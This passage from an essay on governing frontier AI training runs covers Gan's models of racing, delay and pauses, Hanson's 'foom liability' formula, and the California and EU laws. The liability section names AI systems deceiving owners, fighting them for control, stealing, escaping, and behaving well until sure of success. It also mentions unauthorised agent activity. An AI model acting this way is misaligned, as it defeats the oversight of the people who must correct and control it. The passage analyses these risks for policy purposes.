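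Perplexity suits this purpose in that developers can forecast it before a run. Like the loss, however, it may barely change while a model acquires a rare and dangerous skill. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains have driven much of the progress since 2024, so the proposal would have to rely heavily on its other tests.

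### How much a delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers an economic model of what developers gain by slowing down. It divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from running a model that already exists, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained. Step hazard is close to the worry about a single training run. The total hazard per month is

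*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. "Speed" is how fast capability rises. The numbers *h* and *k* set the two kinds of hazard at each capability level. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

Suppose a developer raises capability by 0.1 over either one month or two. At the slower pace, the step hazard per month is half as large but lasts twice as long, so if *k* and *S* stay the same, the total step hazard is *k* × 0.1 either way. Dividing a large step into small ones therefore helps only if people learn something between steps, and the state hazard keeps accumulating in the meantime.

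In Gan's main example, *S* rises by 0.086 a month, so each month of delay cuts the hazard still ahead by about 8%. If the hazard ahead totals 0.5 (a 39% chance of catastrophe), one month's delay removes about 0.04. The delay is worthwhile if another month at the present level adds less hazard than that. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add hazard. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether work on today's models helps with much stronger ones, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

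The rest of the model is about competition among three companies. Each puts half its computation into capability research and 5% into safety. Computation doubles every six months, and the whole rise from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. Progress accelerates, so the second half of the rise takes only about three months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in that period. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain, but the company that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize.

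At this pace the companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend the time from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Raising every company's safety share to 25% without limiting speed would reduce it only to 53.6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace, and the risk falls much less.

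Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest for the prize. The companies also race because each bears only part of the danger it creates, so the contest's share of the added risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap between the risk under racing and the risk under the common rule if the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. An odd consequence is that if every company published its findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real open releases come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

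The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% risk under a regime of outside assessors and government limits are all judgments from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote as a worked example. Gan used the 40% figure to set the rate of safety learning. The strength of competition in the model is whatever value makes the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real competition is this fierce. The model also assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches 1.

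The model has two further problems when applied to the single-run scenario. First, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed racing when the rise takes less than about 13 months, so the model is least useful where foom begins. Second, it leaves out testing. Knowledge accumulates with time and money, regardless of what the last checkpoint revealed, so the model can show that delay might be valuable but not whether a particular test would catch a dangerous AI system.

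A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers pauses between countries. A pause stops step hazard while state hazard continues, and computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it cheats at the start of the pause, but under six months if it cheats two years later. Both countries would willingly keep to the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much. These figures depend on assumptions like those above, but it is plausible that a pause gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Any safety work it is meant to allow should therefore start at once.

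### Damages for near misses

Hanson, who doubts that foom is likely, has proposed a way to discourage it that would cost little if he is right. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he suggests that the owner of an AI that causes certain kinds of harm should pay damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, it acted as an agent, it had a wide range of tasks, it intentionally deceived people, its values changed greatly, it fought its owners for control of itself, it stole property, and its owners monitored it negligently.

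If *M* and *H* are $10 million each, *F* is 3 and four conditions apply, the damages are $20 million × 3⁴, or $1.62 billion. If the owner avoids negligence through careful monitoring, only three conditions apply and the damages fall to $540 million, a saving of over a billion dollars. If all eight apply, the damages are about $131 billion. Because of *M*, an incident that came close to disaster but hurt hardly anyone would still lead to large damages.

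Hanson wants the liability to be strict. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was careful. With dynamite or a pet tiger, it is hard to say how much care is enough, so owners pay for the harm however careful they were. Hanson thinks the same rule should apply to AI that might foom. Since the damages could exceed what an owner has, he would also require insurance. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the insurers would have to stay solvent in the future they were insuring against.

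One objection is that nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Hanson replies that foom, as usually described, requires many specific things to happen together, so each such disaster should have many corresponding near misses in which one of them fails. For example, the AI might try to hide its plans but be noticed, or escape but not be capable enough to do lasting damage. If a project has a 1% chance of a near miss that would cost its owner $1.62 billion, the owner should be willing to spend up to $16.2 million to prevent it, and the same precautions may also prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky, who rarely agrees with Hanson about foom, commented, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

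The reply holds as long as near misses and disasters have the same causes. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some near misses happen early enough for developers to learn from them. But a system that behaved well until it was sure of success, as Cotra imagines, might produce no near misses for which anyone could sue. The formula also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about near misses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that risked paying a billion dollars for each such disclosure might make fewer of them, unless the penalty for concealment were even higher.

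### Which laws reach a training run

Ordinary liability law applies even before release, because the owner of a damaged computer can sue whether or not the model that damaged it was for sale. Most AI-specific rules apply only once a model is released. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is a partial exception. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The more detailed report on a particular model is due only when the developer releases that model.

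The European Union's AI Act mostly takes effect when a company puts a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The largest models are a partial exception. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, and the developer can learn this before the run is over. Developers that follow the act's voluntary code of practice are also expected to assess risk throughout a model's life, including its development.

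OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets these duties. OpenAI applies its process for both laws to models it has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. An ordinary training run seems to fall largely outside this process. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, includes no penalties or limit on speed.

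Neither the Californian nor the European law requires a developer to get permission before starting or resuming a run. OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds might change that, but InfoCom reports that it leaves open how they would be enforced and what role governments would play. In September OpenAI itself decided to stop training its strongest models, and OpenAI itself also decided, on 1 October, that they were safe enough for training to continue.
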